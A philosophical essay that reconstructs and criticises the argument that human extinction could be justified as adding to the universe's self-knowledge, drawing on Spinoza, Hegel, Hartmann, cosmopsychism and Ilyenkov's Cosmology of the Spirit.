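# Can human extinction be justified as a contribution to the universe's self-knowledge?

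## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to work?

According to the self-knowledge argument, the universe comes to know itself through thinking beings, and human extinction is acceptable if it serves that knowledge. For example, an astronomer is made of the same matter as the stars, so when she learns how stars burn, a part of the universe has learned something about the universe. Cosmic self-knowledge is knowledge of this kind.

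The idea has several sources. The German idealists Hegel and Schelling held that nature aims to become conscious of itself. In the twentieth century, the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov imagined thinking beings giving their lives to renew a dying universe, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted that minds would finally converge, and the physicist Frank Tipler tried to ground that convergence in physics. The British scientist James Lovelock expected machines to take over the work of understanding, and some technologists today welcome the prospect. Most of the older writers were making a prediction or offering consolation, not arguing that anyone may end humanity. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction that adds this permission to their claims about the universe.

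### The premises

1. The universe can know itself, through the thinking beings in it.
2. This knowledge is the universe's purpose, or is good for its own sake, and so gives people reasons to act.
3. The value of this knowledge can outweigh what human extinction destroys.
4. Humanity's end would add to this knowledge.
5. Someone is entitled to accept the exchange on behalf of those who would die.

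The argument needs each of its premises. Premise 1 is only a description, and a true description need not give anyone a reason to act. Premise 2 supplies a reason, which can rest either on natural teleology, the view that nature itself tends toward certain ends, such as the appearance of minds, or simply on the judgement that knowledge is good. Premise 3 gives that reason enough weight to matter against eight billion lives and everything that might follow them. Someone could accept these three premises and still strongly oppose extinction because humans are the only knowers the universe is sure to have. Premise 4 is meant to answer that objection. Together, the first four premises show at most that the exchange would make the world better. The argument also needs premise 5 because it is sometimes wrong to impose an improvement.

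Defenders sometimes add an optional premise about fate. Its modest form says that humanity will end anyway, so hastening the end loses less than it seems. Its ambitious form says that knowledge can last forever, so the gain has no limit. The modest form has good scientific support. A post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom lists ways humanity could end even if it avoids destroying itself: a comet or a nearby supernova, later a brightening sun that kills plant life and boils off the oceans, and finally, most likely, heat death, a state of the universe in which no usable energy differences remain. Yet the same post urges people to prevent every extinction they can. It also holds that scientific and artistic works will not outlast the species, which counts against the ambitious form. Heat death, if it comes, would also end any successors to humanity. In either form, the fate premise only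 changes the size of the gains and losses weighed in premise 3 and cannot replace any of the five required premises.

### What kind of value the knowledge would need

Something has final value if it is good for its own sake and not merely for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually, perhaps at pleasure, the only answer left is that the thing "just is" good, and that thing is the source of the value of everything before it in the chain. Most everyday arguments for science appeal only to its usefulness. Vaccines and earthquake warnings, for example, are useful to people and would stop being useful if humans went extinct. The self-knowledge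 argument works only if knowledge is good even when it helps no human being.

Many philosophers have held that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. William Frankena's list of such goods, which the encyclopedia reproduces, includes knowledge and understanding. It also includes life, friendship, love, freedom and the experience of beauty, so being on the list doesn't give knowledge priority over the things extinction would destroy. G. E. Moore proposed testing a supposed good by imagining it existing entirely alone. He used the test against the view that only pleasure counts, because he thought it absurd to prefer a world of pleasure alone to one with slightly less pleasure that also held knowledge, love and beauty. By the same test, a universe that contained a perfect understanding of itself but no affection or enjoyment seems just as impoverished.

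Distinguishing final value from intrinsic value helps the argument. Something has final value if it is good for its own sake, whereas its intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) draws this distinction and reports that Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill all accept final values that are not intrinsic. Cosmic self-knowledge seems special because the knower is part of what she knows. This is a relation, and on this view a relation can be enough to make something good for its own sake.

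The argument also needs impersonal value, the kind that makes the world better even if it is better for nobody in particular. In *For Kevin's Sake*, Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguishes what is good, period, from what is good for someone. A villain's health, for example, is good for him, but one may still think it makes the world worse. Knowledge gained through extinction would not benefit the dead, and it is not obvious that the universe can benefit from anything. A machine that outlived humanity might benefit, but then the proposal is that some should die so that others may gain, which sounds much less noble. A defender will therefore want to say that the knowledge is good, period. Whether anything is good in that way remains an open question. In *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma reviews attempts to show that one or the other notion is incoherent or superfluous, and finds them illuminating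 but not decisive.

A defender who wins that debate has still shown only what kind of value is at stake, not how much of it there is. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) raises the question of amount for philosophers who think humanity has a final value of its own, beyond the welfare of the people in it. He asks them to compare extinction with an endless future in which every life is miserable. He thinks extinction is plainly better, so there must be some amount of misery that humanity's own value cannot outweigh. To test how much it can outweigh, he considers a long series of futures, each the same as the one before except that one life is slightly better. He argues that these philosophers must either let humanity's own value make up for lives not worth living or draw an arbitrary line. Fanciullo's targets want humanity to survive, but a defender of the self-knowledge argument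 faces the same problem. She also weighs a value other than welfare against human lives, so she has to say how much knowledge is worth how many lives.

### Three different ends

People who say they accept "the end of humanity" may be thinking of different events. One is a natural end millions or billions of years from now, which nobody chooses and perhaps nobody can prevent. By itself, such an end adds nothing to the universe's self-knowledge. It only ends the inquiry, unless humans have passed on what they learned.

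In the replacement version of the argument, a successor, usually a machine, takes over humanity's role as knower. Whether this counts as extinction depends on what "humanity" means, and Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers have reached no clear agreement on that. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, explains that most people take the word to mean *Homo sapiens*, while many futurists include any successors we might have, however different and even if wholly non-biological. Some of these futurists add a condition, such as that the successors have a moral status comparable to ours. On the wide definition, our species could vanish completely without human extinction having happened. Two people can therefore agree that extinction must not happen while one works to bring about what the other dreads. Torres counts welcoming such a replacement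 as a form of pro-extinctionism, whatever its supporters call it.

The most drastic possibility is conversion of the biosphere, in which some agent turns all living things, and the parts of the planet they inhabit, into material for computing or observation. This could happen without replacement if the machines that dismantled the forests understood nothing, and a machine civilisation could replace humanity but leave the forests alone. Conversion would also destroy much that a knower might want to know about, since living things are part of the universe. Evidence that humanity will die out in the far future does not support replacement now, and a case for replacement does not settle what should happen to other species.

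### Four meanings of "acceptable"

"Acceptable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that humanity's end is not something to mourn, that people may allow it, that they may cause it, or that they must cause it.

Suppose a man of ninety-four dies in his sleep after a long and happy life. His daughter may sincerely say that there is nothing to mourn, and his doctor may have been right to withhold a ventilator he had refused. Neither judgment implies that his nephew would have been permitted to smother him the night before, let alone obliged to. The nephew could truthfully say, as the daughter might, that the old man had lived well and would have died soon. But those remarks are about how a death fits into a life, and killing is wrong because of what the killer does to someone who has not agreed to it. If inevitability were a defence, it would excuse every murder, since everyone dies. A promise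 to spend the inheritance on scientific research would not justify the killing either.

The same gap exists for the species as a whole. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity disappears, though people have sound personal reasons to want others to come after them. The Philosopher's Beard blog post *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* distinguishes being extinct, which no one experiences, from being made extinct, which is unpleasant, as Epicurus distinguished death from dying. Both views give reasons to be calm about a future without people, but neither justifies killing anyone. Lenman's view also fits poorly with the self-knowledge argument, because if the timing of extinction has no impersonal importance, there is no impersonal reason to hasten it.

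Like the daughter, most of the older authors are concerned with consolation, which requires only premise 1 and perhaps the claim in premise 2 that the knowledge is good. People can take comfort in the thought that humanity understood something while it lasted without weighing lives against knowledge. The claim that someone is permitted to cause humanity's replacement, or the conversion of the biosphere, requires all five premises. To show that doing so is required, a defender also needs a reason so strong that humanity may not decline.

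### The argument among other views of extinction

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Two people might agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity, but one might be thinking only of the suffering and early deaths of some eight billion people. The other might care about those too, but chiefly about all the future people who would never live. Carl Sagan put their number at 500 trillion if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. Derek Parfit illustrated the disagreement by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last one per cent would also end humanity's whole future.

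People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view count only the process of going extinct, so they think extinction is exactly as bad as the dying it involves. People who hold a further-loss view think the state of Being Extinct is also bad, because it rules out people, art or discoveries. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most of them condemn any violent way of bringing it about.

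In its strong form, the self-knowledge argument holds that *Homo sapiens* should give way to something that knows more. This is a pro-extinctionist position with a further-loss theorist's values. Pro-extinctionists usually argue that extinction would end something bad, such as human suffering or damage to the natural world. This argument appeals instead to an increase in something good, knowledge, which other philosophers cite as a reason for humanity to continue. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that an early extinction would be a shame because humanity has important work left to do. Knutzen's main example of this work is science. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, Knutzen argues, but it is no reason to keep the human story going, while finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be one. So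 the high value that premise 2 places on knowledge counts, on its face, against extinction, and only premise 4 can make it count in favor. An equivalence theorist will not get as far as premise 4, because on her view the state after extinction has no value to set against the dying. The older authors' consolation about a distant end is not pro-extinctionist, since a person can be reconciled to an event without preferring it.

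### Hartmann and the end of suffering

The self-knowledge argument is easy to confuse with the much more common argument for extinction as a way to end suffering. Eduard von Hartmann, a German philosopher born in 1842, made an extreme version of that argument and also considered cosmic self-knowledge. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), part of which The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive reprints, he traced everything that exists to one unconscious being, whose blind will makes the world exist and whose reason shapes it. He argued that because willing always brings more pain than pleasure, the best attainable state is painlessness, and that the way to reach it is for willing to stop everywhere at once.

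Hartmann thought human extinction would not end the misery of existence. If everyone gave up having children, he wrote, the Unconscious would take the next opportunity to fashion "a new man or a similar type", and the misery would begin again. He wanted to abolish the universe instead, which he thought required three conditions. Most of the spirit active in the world must be concentrated in humanity. Humanity must come to see the folly of willing and long for non-existence. And the peoples of the earth must be able to communicate well enough to resolve together, at one moment, to stop willing. The cosmos would then vanish, because only will sustains it. Hartmann allowed that this could happen without everyone's agreement, provided that those who made the resolution embodied more than half of the world's active spirit.

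On the way to this plan he quoted Hegel and Schelling on self-consciousness as the aim of the world. He agreed with them that nature develops toward consciousness, but denied that consciousness could be the final goal, calling that "a vain self-mirroring". Self-reflection might be excusable in a beautiful world, he argued, but in a wretched one it only doubles the torment. Hartmann therefore treats knowledge as the means to ending suffering, whereas the self-knowledge argument makes knowledge the goal and human extinction either the means or a loss accepted for its sake. A person could accept either argument and reject the other. A proof that life is worth living, for example, would refute Hartmann's argument without affecting the self-knowledge argument.

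The standard reply to Hartmann also applies to the argument from self-knowledge. An article in The Conversation argues that he confused eradicating suffering with eradicating sufferers, when one could remove the causes of pain and keep the creatures who feel it. Someone who wants more knowledge must explain why the universe should lose its existing knowers instead of gaining others alongside them. But Hartmann had an advantage over later writers. He believed that a single being feels and thinks through every brain, so he could speak literally of the world looking at itself. Anyone who doesn't share that belief needs another account of who is doing the knowing.

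## What could it mean for the universe to know itself?

Few people who now say that the universe knows itself share Hartmann's metaphysics. Most know the phrase from a television series, but the idea is about three and a half centuries old, and its meaning has changed a lot.

### From Spinoza to Nagel

In his *Ethics*, published posthumously in 1677, Baruch Spinoza held that only one thing exists independently, which he called God or Nature, and that every human mind is one of the ways in which it exists. He concluded in Part 5, proposition 36, that when a mind loves God through understanding, its love is "part of the infinite love wherewith God loves himself". In his proof, a mind that understands itself as an effect of God is an activity of God's, so God regards himself in that mind, though only "in so far as he can be explained through the human mind". The Spinoza scholar Yitzhak Melamed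 calls the claim that God loves himself surprising, and it is, because earlier in Part 5 Spinoza had denied that God, strictly speaking, loves or hates anyone.

Human beings give Spinoza's God nothing he lacks, because his love of himself is already infinite. Spinoza offered his readers comfort by arguing that the more a mind understands, the less it fears death.

Human minds matter more for G. W. F. Hegel. He wrote in section 564 of *Philosophy of Mind*, the last part of his *Encyclopaedia* (1830 edition), that "God is God only so far as he knows himself", and that this self-knowledge is "a self-consciousness in man". He credited the thought to an 1829 book by the jurist Carl Friedrich Göschel. Hegel was answering theologians who held that people can know nothing of God. He replied that a God who hid himself would be envious, and that Plato and Aristotle had already denied that God is envious.

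Hegel may not have thought of the world as a single knower. In section 391 he warned against treating the world-soul as "a single subject" and wrote that it has its "actual truth only in individuals". But that passage is about mind at its lowest stage, barely separate from nature, so it does not settle what he thought about God.

The English biologist Julian Huxley relied on evolution rather than God in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. He began by saying that "the universe is becoming conscious of itself" in "one tiny fragment of the universe", a few human beings, and perhaps also on the planets of other stars. He compared humanity to a managing director of evolution who never applied for the post and can't resign, and whose job is to realise human possibilities as fully as people can. Huxley proposed the name "transhumanism" for this programme, by which he meant "man remaining man, but transcending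 himself", and he counted the welfare of future generations among humanity's duties.

"We are a way for the cosmos to know itself," Carl Sagan told viewers in *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), the final episode of his series *Cosmos*. Much of the episode concerns the danger of nuclear war, and Sagan used the idea to argue against running that risk. He said humans owe it "not just to ourselves, but also to that cosmos" to survive, and he ended the accompanying book, *Cosmos* (1980), with the same obligation. Sagan is the person defenders of the self-knowledge argument are most likely to quote, but his conclusion is almost exactly the reverse of theirs.

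In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel described each human life as part of "the universe gradually waking up and becoming aware of itself". Jones (2013), in *The Universe Is Waking Up*, takes this sentence to express the vision behind the whole book. Nagel is an atheist, but he favours natural teleology. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, accepted the phrase but not the teleology. He wrote that the universe has indeed woken up, but only "in a local, accidental and low-key sense", so he and Nagel disagree about nearly everything that would make the waking important.

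### Three readings

The phrase "the universe knows itself" can mean three things. The weak reading is only that some parts of the universe know things about other parts. On the middle reading, many knowers together form a community that knows, as a team of researchers might. On the strong reading, the universe is one subject with its own point of view, and that subject has the knowledge.

Milem (2022), in *The Universe Waking Up*, defends the weak reading at length. The argument requires only that the universe have some unity and that human beings be conscious. Milem finds the unity in the laws of nature. Unlike a grocery bag, which has little to do with the groceries in it, the universe has the same regularities throughout, and these have produced everything in it. A human mind is the result of the universe at work, just as a mountain range is the result of geology, weather and erosion.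 Milem therefore counts what people know as the universe's knowledge, but denies that any cosmic mind gathers it together. The argument also doesn't depend on whether minds were bound to appear.

The German philosopher Markus Gabriel has mocked what he calls "the lovely romantic view that nature opens its eyes in us". Gabriel argues that to exist is to appear in some domain, as Hamlet appears in a play. A world that contained every domain would have no further domain to appear in, so there is no such world. Milem answers that the romantic view needs only the universe that cosmologists study, which Gabriel agrees exists. That seems right, because someone who says that the universe has woken up does not need a theory about everything, including numbers and Hamlet.

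The weak reading is true, then, but the same reasoning supports many other claims. When a cow eats grass, one part of the universe digests another, so we could also say that the universe digests itself. We could say that it misunderstands itself whenever someone believes a horoscope. Consciousness did make the universe qualitatively different, as Milem would reply, but digestion did too.

The word "itself" is also loose here. When an astronomer studies a star, neither the astronomer nor the star is the universe. When a cosmologist works out the age of the universe, a part of the universe knows something about the whole. In ordinary self-knowledge, the knower and the known are the same individual, and the knower recognises this. A woman who reads in an old newspaper about a baby left at a railway station, without realising that she was the baby, has learned a fact about herself but still lacks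 self-knowledge. Human beings recognise themselves as parts of the universe, but that is human self-knowledge. The universe would have self-knowledge of its own only on the strong reading.

The middle reading is more plausibly about something larger than individual people. If two surveyors map an island, one walking the north coast and the other the south, nobody knows how long the coastline is until they meet, although between them they have measured all of it. Once they exchange notebooks, they can work out the length, and it's natural to say that the survey team has found it. The work on a large scientific project is so divided that perhaps no member could justify the final result alone. The middle reading requires at most that a group can know something no member knows, though philosophers disagree about whether that is really possible.

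Huxley had something like this in mind when he listed "pooling conscious experience" among human abilities, and Milem also stresses that people combine what they know, chiefly through language. Milem thinks animals take part too, as when people use pigs to find truffles.

But the group is always much smaller than the universe. If the surveyors never meet, there is no team and nobody knows the length of the coast. Likewise, astronomers in another galaxy who never hear from us don't form a community with us, however much each side learns. Spinoza thought otherwise, at least about minds in so far as they understand. He wrote in a note to proposition 40 that all of them together make up God's infinite intellect, and he didn't require them to communicate. But he could say so because he already believed in the one God whose intellect it was. Without that belief, the largest group of knowers we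 can point to is humanity, with its instruments, its libraries and perhaps its animals, and human extinction would be meant to benefit this community by killing its members.

### When does a part's knowledge belong to the whole?

Going beyond the weak reading requires an inference from "a part of the universe knows" to "the universe knows". Inferences from part to whole are sometimes good. We say that a person sees, even though she does so with her eyes, and if her hand is bleeding, then she is bleeding.

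But a whole doesn't always share the properties of its parts. A man reading in a library doesn't make the building literate. Milem mentions the painter Cézanne's remark that the landscape was thinking itself in him and that he was its consciousness, but the landscape learned nothing about its own colours from having Cézanne in it.

A person sees only when the signals from her eyes reach the rest of her and she can use them, for example to step back onto the pavement. If a surgeon cut her optic nerves and left her eyes in place, her retinas would still respond to light, but she would be blind. So the difference between her eyes and the reader in the library can't simply be that her eyes are part of her. At least two conditions seem necessary for a whole to know something through one of its parts. What happens in the part must be available to the whole, and the whole must be the kind of thing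 that can use it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* makes the related point that several things become one only through a particular relation, not just by being close together. Bricks have to be stuck together to compose a house, and organs have to work together to keep an organism alive.

The library example confirms this if we think of the institution instead of the building. A library with a catalogue and competent staff can tell you that it has a certain book and that the book is due back on Thursday. It's reasonable to say that the library knows this, since what one librarian types at the returns desk guides what another tells you on the telephone. This is the middle reading again, and it works because the staff are connected in the right way. The man reading a novel by the window isn't connected to them in that way, so he adds nothing to what the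 library knows.

The universe looks much more like the building. Milem compares humanity's role in the universe to the brain's role in a person, and adds that the two are "similar though not identical". The important difference is that a brain receives signals from the body and controls it, while the discoveries people make on Earth have so far stayed almost entirely on Earth. What people learn about the Andromeda galaxy will not affect it, and light from Earth takes about two and a half million years to get there. Most galaxies that telescopes can see are receding so fast that no signal sent today will ever reach them.

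Having the same laws everywhere also isn't enough to make the universe know what one of its parts knows. Every game of chess follows the same rules, but when White wins a game, chess itself hasn't won anything. Common laws make the universe a single subject for people to study, as chemistry is, but they don't make the universe something that does the studying.

### A universe with a mind of its own

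Some philosophers would reject this comparison with a building because they accept cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious. If they are right, the universe is a single subject that could know itself in the ordinary sense, as the strong reading requires.

Its supporters reach this view in two steps. They begin with panpsychism, on which consciousness is a basic feature of the world and present everywhere. Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, sets out a well-known argument for panpsychism that Nagel published in 1979:

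- Consciousness is real.
- No physical property of a thing implies that it is conscious.
- A complex thing gets its properties from its ingredients and from their effects on one another.
- Any piece of matter could, with enough rearranging, become any other, including a living brain.

It follows that the ingredients of a stone must already have something mental about them. Otherwise consciousness would appear from nowhere when the same ingredients formed a brain.

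Panpsychists have usually placed these basic minds in the smallest particles. They then have to explain how billions of tiny minds could add up to one human mind, which philosophers call the combination problem. Cosmopsychists avoid this problem by holding that the cosmos is the one basic thing and that everything else, including particles, depends on it. An article carried by the news site Noozhawk calls the opposite picture, in which small things combine to make big ones, the "Lego brick" view and argues that it fits poorly with quantum entanglement. Physicists can fully describe two entangled particles only by describing the pair. If the cosmos and consciousness are both basic, the natural conclusion is that the cosmos is conscious.

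Some cosmopsychists go further and argue that the universe has aims. Closer To Truth, a site on science and philosophy, describes Philip Goff's "teleological cosmopsychism", the view that a conscious cosmos with goals explains why the constants of physics are so well suited to life. It would be odd for a cosmos that made life possible on purpose to favor ending it.

The main difficulty for cosmopsychism is explaining how one cosmic mind relates to the many separate minds of people and animals, which is the combination problem in reverse. Wager's thesis, *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, calls this a serious problem, though it favours the cosmic approach in other respects. Miller turns the problem into an argument that no subject can be part of another, starting from two features of any conscious subject. The first is unity. If you hear rain and feel cold at the same moment, there is something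 it is like to have the two experiences together. The second is a boundary, meaning that your experiences are not joined in this way to anyone else's. William James was referring to this boundary when he described each feeling as "shut in its own skin, windowless".

Suppose Ana has toothache in Lima while Ben drinks coffee in Oslo. If both are parts of one cosmic mind, that mind experiences the toothache and the taste of coffee together. Ana's toothache is then joined to an experience outside her own, so she has no boundary and, on Miller's definition, is not a subject. If her boundary does hold, there is a break inside the cosmic mind, so that mind is not unified and the cosmos is not a subject. Ana and the cosmos therefore cannot both be subjects. Miller points out that the same reasoning is a problem for ordinary panpsychists, because it also stops tiny minds from being parts of Ana.

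Cosmopsychists and their allies have several replies. Miller prefers to make unity relative, so that the toothache and the coffee could belong together for the cosmos but not for Ana. Petersen (2021), in *Non-Constitutive Cosmopsychism*, gives up the idea that the cosmic mind constitutes ours and proposes a different relation between them. Shani and Keppler, in *Beyond Combination*, look for an answer in the zero-point field of physics, the energy that remains even in empty space. Kastrup (2018), in *The Universe in Consciousness*, holds that only cosmic consciousness exists and that people are "dissociated alters" of it, much as a patient's mind can seem to split into several personalities. None of these proposals has won general agreement.

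Theories of how one cosmic mind divides into many also matter for the self-knowledge argument, though they weren't developed to address it. An astronomer's discovery adds to what the universe knows only if it reaches the cosmic mind from hers. In people with dissociative identity disorder, one personality often can't remember what another did the day before. If the boundaries between minds are like that, the astronomer could understand the stars perfectly without the cosmic mind learning anything. The better a theory explains why one person's mind is cut off from another's, the more it needs to explain how the cosmic mind isn't cut off from both.

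### Who gains?

A defender of the self-knowledge argument therefore faces a dilemma. The weak reading is true, but it adds no new beneficiary. Astronomy benefits astronomers and everyone who reads about it or uses it, and they are the people whose extinction is under discussion. Milem calls human awareness a "service" to the universe, but accepts that the universe is less than a person and that the idea imposes no duties on anyone. Milem suggests asking whether it would be a shame if all the waterfalls and sunsets existed with nobody to see them. Many people will judge that such a world would be worse, but nobody has shown that the waterfalls themselves would be worse off.

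The defender can fairly reply that she never needed a beneficiary, because the value she has in mind is impersonal. But then the universe plays no role in her argument, which rests only on the claim that more knowledge is better. She might answer that knowledge is especially valuable when the knower is part of what she knows. Yet every possible knower is part of the universe, including a beetle collector and any successor to humanity, so this special value gives no reason to prefer one knower to another.

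The strong reading adds a new beneficiary, the universe itself, but it depends on a contested theory of mind. Most philosophers reject that theory and its supporters have not agreed on how it works, so using it to decide whether everyone should die would involve a lot of uncertainty.

The strong reading may also make both humans and their successors unnecessary. Milem observes that a universe that is conscious as a whole was conscious before any animal evolved, so it does not need people to make it conscious. The same is true in Advaita Vedanta, the Hindu school in which the only reality is Brahman, an infinite consciousness that exists whether or not humans do. But a conscious universe might still know little. Spinoza remarked that an infant's mind is "scarcely conscious of itself", and a cosmic mind might be like an infant's, conscious but ignorant. It could then learn something from astronomers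 if their discoveries reached it. However, cosmopsychists' arguments for a conscious universe do not show that it lacks information about stars, which are parts of it.

Hegel's God would suit the defender better, since on one common interpretation he comes to know himself only in human minds. Such a God would depend on us, but he would also lose his self-knowledge when the last human died, unless some other mind had already taken over that role.

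## If humanity must end anyway, can its end be given a purpose?

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–79), who drew on Hegel and Spinoza, thought that some mind would always exist somewhere, even after the last human died. He also imagined thinking beings who destroy themselves so that a dying universe can begin again.

Ilyenkov wrote *Cosmology of the Spirit* in the 1950s and called it a "philosophical-poetic phantasmagoria". He read it aloud to friends and visitors in his Moscow apartment over decades, according to the entry *Ilyenkov, Evald* in the online encyclopedia Filosofia. After his suicide, his former dissertation supervisor opposed including the essay in a selection of his works, according to its translator's *A Commentary on Evald Ilyenkov's Cosmology of the Spirit* (Vivaldi, 2017). A Soviet journal printed the essay in 1988, and the full text followed in 1991. It did not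 appear in English until 2017.

The idea owed a lot to Ilyenkov's friend Pobisk Kuznetsov, a scientist who had spent time in a labour camp for running an unauthorised student discussion group. The group discussed what purpose life serves in the universe. Kuznetsov thought that life works against entropy, the tendency of energy to spread out until it can't be used.

### The steps of the argument

Ilyenkov started from a universe that is infinite in space and has no beginning. He argued that matter produces thinking brains wherever conditions allow, and that in infinite space conditions always allow it somewhere. Brains die out in one place while they develop in another, so matter is never without thought. In Spinoza's terms, an attribute belongs to the very nature of the one independent thing, while a mode is only a particular state of it. Ilyenkov called thought an attribute of matter, so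 that neither can exist without the other, whereas cruder materialists treated thought as a lucky by-product.

This step is weak because something can always be happening somewhere in an infinite universe without being part of the nature of matter, as is probably true of sneezing. Penzin (2018), in *Contingency and Necessity in Evald Ilyenkov's Communist Cosmology*, admires the essay but concedes that a decisive argument for the necessity of thought "remains to be discovered". Ilyenkov went on to look for something that only thought could do.

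Ilyenkov also claimed that nothing higher than thought can exist. He argued that if something stood to thought as life stands to chemistry, its laws would not be laws of thought, so thinking beings could never understand them. The world would then contain a realm closed to reason, which he thought people might as well call God, and philosophy would be impossible. He inferred that development has an upper limit, and that it must also have a lower one, some simplest form of matter. Between the two, matter moves in what he called a "big circle".

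Everything finite perishes, including humanity. In *Dialectics of Nature*, Friedrich Engels described a cooling sun, ice advancing from the poles, and the last people crowding around the equator until they froze there too. Ilyenkov found this absurd. He thought people who had already learned to release nuclear energy would hardly die millions of years later "like a helpless puppy" on a frozen planet, because they could make their own heat. But no shelter could protect them from the opposite extreme, the glowing gas from which new stars form.

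That raised the question of where the gas would come from. Stars radiate their heat into space, and physicists predicted heat death because they knew of no process that gathers it up again. Engels objected that if the process ran only one way, something outside nature must have set it going. He concluded that the lost heat must somehow become usable again, and left it to later scientists to find out how. Ilyenkov added that in infinite time a one-way process would have finished long ago. He proposed a single solution to two problems, how minds end and how dead matter becomes hot again.

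Ilyenkov's solution was a chain reaction. Burning wood breaks up molecules and releases a little energy, while splitting atomic nuclei releases far more. He extrapolated that the smaller and simpler the structure, the more energy its destruction would yield, without limit. Thinking beings at a very high point of their development, with their part of the universe close to heat death, would destroy one of the simplest particles and set off a reaction in all the cold matter around them. The matter would turn into glowing gas and they would die. He accepted that the reaction must stop somewhere, since an infinite universe can't all burn. New stars and planets would form as a result of what these beings had done, and eventually new minds would appear.

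Most of this frame comes from Engels, who wrote that matter will "exterminate its highest creation", the thinking mind, and must with the same necessity produce it again elsewhere. Ilyenkov added a role for the mind in this cycle. In doing so, he departed from Spinoza, who had denied that minds can set bodies in motion.

### What Ilyenkov meant by "justified"

Near the end of the essay, Ilyenkov wrote that his hypothesis shows the death of humankind as "justified as an absolutely necessary act". He argued that humanity dies in every account of the future, and that the accounts differ only in what its death means. If thought vanished without having any effect, he wrote, it would be like mould on a cooling planet, or a beautiful flower that bears no fruit. He uses "justified" here mostly to mean "not pointless", as a consolation.

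But Ilyenkov offered more than consolation. He wrote that thinking beings have a "cosmological duty" to act, and that in dying they repay a debt to Mother Nature, who once gave birth to them. Those remote descendants would be obliged to bring about the end. Of the older writers in this report, apart from Hartmann, he comes closest to endorsing deliberate extinction.

He drew no such conclusion for people alive today. Millions of years would pass first, and a classless society would have to flourish. Meanwhile, the only real way to serve the highest aims of thought was to struggle for that society. He wrote that "nothing is added" to this struggle by the hypothesis except a proud awareness of its larger meaning, which he called "purely aesthetic" for now. He also observed that people don't give up when they learn that they will die one day.

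Ilyenkov's hypothesis is not a version of the self-knowledge argument either. He denied that the universe has any aim, including the one he found in Hegel, the World Spirit's understanding of itself. The sacrifice doesn't increase what anyone knows, because it destroys humanity's records along with humanity, and the new minds have to start from nothing. Ilyenkov also claimed that matter as a whole never develops and always contains minds at every stage, which on a natural reading means that the universe's knowledge can't grow overall. At most, the sacrifice could bring knowers back to a region that would otherwise have none, but Premise 4 requires more knowledge than would have existed if humanity had carried on.

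His claim that nothing surpasses thought is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace humans with a higher kind of mind, because it implies that there is no higher kind. A successor might think faster or know more, but it would still be thinking, as humans do. Filosofia reports that Ilyenkov later strongly opposed the idea that machines could be more intelligent than people.

Voznyak and Lymonchenko (2020), in *Evald Ilyenkov's Cosmological Reflections*, acknowledge that Ilyenkov's essay never gives a convincing reason why the thinking brain should be the highest form of matter. His argument shows that philosophers would not welcome a higher form, which is no evidence that one can't exist. A higher form could exist even if humans couldn't understand it, just as algebra exists though dogs can't follow it. Still, the argument raises a problem for anyone who advocates replacing humanity.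 If humans could understand what the successor knows, it isn't a different kind of knowledge, and if they could never understand it, they have little basis for judging that it is worth dying for.

### How commentators have read the essay

The Russian author Nikolai Nosov put Ilyenkov in a book called *Criminal Philosophers*, along with Socrates and Machiavelli. According to Vivaldi, Nosov charged Ilyenkov with wanting to instil in humanity a "murderous-suicidal aim", the destruction of the universe. The charge leaves out almost everything Ilyenkov said about timing. Vivaldi reads the role Ilyenkov gave to reason as tragic but noble.

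Penzin puts the most weight on the classless society. Penzin thinks a capitalist humanity would never fully develop its intelligence and would be about as far as possible from wanting to sacrifice itself, so without communism there would be no renewal. Penzin also compares the essay to the exercises of the Stoics, who imagined the destruction of the world so that they would worry less about everyday life and gain self-control. Read as such an exercise, the essay doesn't require anyone to die. Voznyak and Lymonchenko don't think communism needs to be the central condition, and they read the second half of the essay as a prose poem.

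In an essay for The Philosophical Salon, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek argues that Ilyenkov started from a mistaken view of reality as a complete, self-regulating Whole, in which every rise has a matching fall. Žižek believes that reality is "cracked, incomplete" and has no such balance. He compares Ilyenkov with the Marquis de Sade, who imagined a crime so total that it would stop nature's cycle of birth and decay and allow new creation. On this reading, both men picture nature as an order that human destruction could affect as a whole. Even without accepting Žižek's own theory of reality, one can agree that nobody has a duty to restore nature's balance if there is none to restore.

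*The Lord of the Rings* (Boris Groys, 2024) also discusses the duty, comparing Ilyenkov's debt to nature with the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's account of gifts, in which whoever accepts a gift is under the giver's power until they return it. On this account, humanity would settle the debt and gain the upper hand over nature by giving back its life. The comparison makes the debt look doubtful, because a dinner guest knows who cooked the meal and could have stayed at home, whereas nobody could have refused to be born, and nature set no terms for life.

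Groys also notices that the supposedly necessary cycle depends on a free decision each time. People might prefer to die slowly in the cold instead. Ilyenkov could reply that in an infinite universe some other civilisation will always agree to act, but he gave no reason to think that such a civilisation will always be close enough.

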